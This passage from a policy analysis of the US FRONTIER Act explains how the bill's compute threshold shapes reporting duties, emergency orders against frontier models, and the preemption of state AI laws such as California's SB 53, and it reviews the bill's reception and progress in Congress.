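The provision would mainly affect companies that first sell access to a model and publish its weights later. If xAI published the weights of Grok 3 after the bill became law, for example, it would probably have to issue a new report, even if it had not changed the weights. A company that published the weights at launch would have to issue a report anyway, because the model would be new.

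The FRONTIER Act could give developers who publish a model's weights an extra duty to report on the risks, whereas in the EU an open licence can remove some of a developer's duties. The extra burden is modest, because developers would not need permission to publish.

### Emergency orders

The bill would also replace June's improvised interventions with a legal procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

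This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition therefore protects developers as well as burdening them. A company with a model above 10^26 operations could sue if the government ignored the procedure. A company with an equally dangerous model below the threshold would be exempt from emergency orders but would lack this protection against other measures, such as export controls.

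An emergency order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, regardless of how much compute they used. But the rest of the bill excludes distilled models that used fewer than 10^26 operations.

### How the definition decides which state rules survive

Preemption is Congress's power to override state law. The bill's preemption clause bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how companies manage that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws targeted.

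The clause protects anyone who trains or owns an AI model, not only frontier developers. Its reach depends on the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers only risks from frontier models. The compute threshold therefore determines which models states may still regulate in the first two areas.

| State rule | Likely result under the July text |
|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework | Overridden |
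| An audit requirement for the laboratory with $20 million in revenue | Overridden, although federal law would not require an audit either |
| A duty to disclose weapons risks from models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Probably survives, because they are not frontier models |
| A duty to report security incidents at developers of smaller models | Unclear |
| Laws to protect children, or rules on what the state government buys | Survive |

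The second row shows the largest gap. A state could not require an audit of the laboratory with few sales because its model is a frontier model, and federal law would not require one because the laboratory's revenue is too low. Similarly, the software company would lose its framework duty under SB 53 without getting a federal one.

The clause on incident reporting is unclear because it refers to incidents involving "an AI model", not only those involving frontier models or catastrophic risks. A court might read it narrowly because its heading mentions "frontier AI", or might read it as blocking state reporting rules for models of every size.

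Raising the compute threshold would also affect the states differently from raising the spending threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, models between 10^26 and 10^27 would no longer be frontier models, and states could arguably regulate them again. If the Under Secretary raised only the spending threshold, some developers would lose their federal duties, but states still could not replace those duties with their own.

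The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement, even though no federal one applied yet.

### Supporters, critics and progress in Congress

Obernolte argues that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. His cosponsor Scott Franklin, also a Republican, says that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill concentrates on a handful of companies. The very large tier fits that description, but the bottom tier covers anyone who crosses the compute threshold. A single federal standard would also spare developers slightly different rules in each state.

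The Center for American Progress describes the bill as an early attempt to address some critical issues, and wants Congress to combine any power to restrict models with disclosure and judicial review. The earlier draft met stronger criticism. A safety group objected that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The stand-alone bill partly addresses that objection with audits and emergency orders, but its preemption clause has no end date, whereas the draft's would have lasted three years.

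Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act with a "federal floor" and a new category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A federal floor normally lets states set stricter rules, so the update may remove much of the July bill's preemption.

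The July text could affect new proposals made in California that same month, which included independent monitors at AI companies and emergency shutdowns. It would probably block the monitors, because they are a form of outside auditing. It might allow a state shutdown power, which is not among its three areas. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
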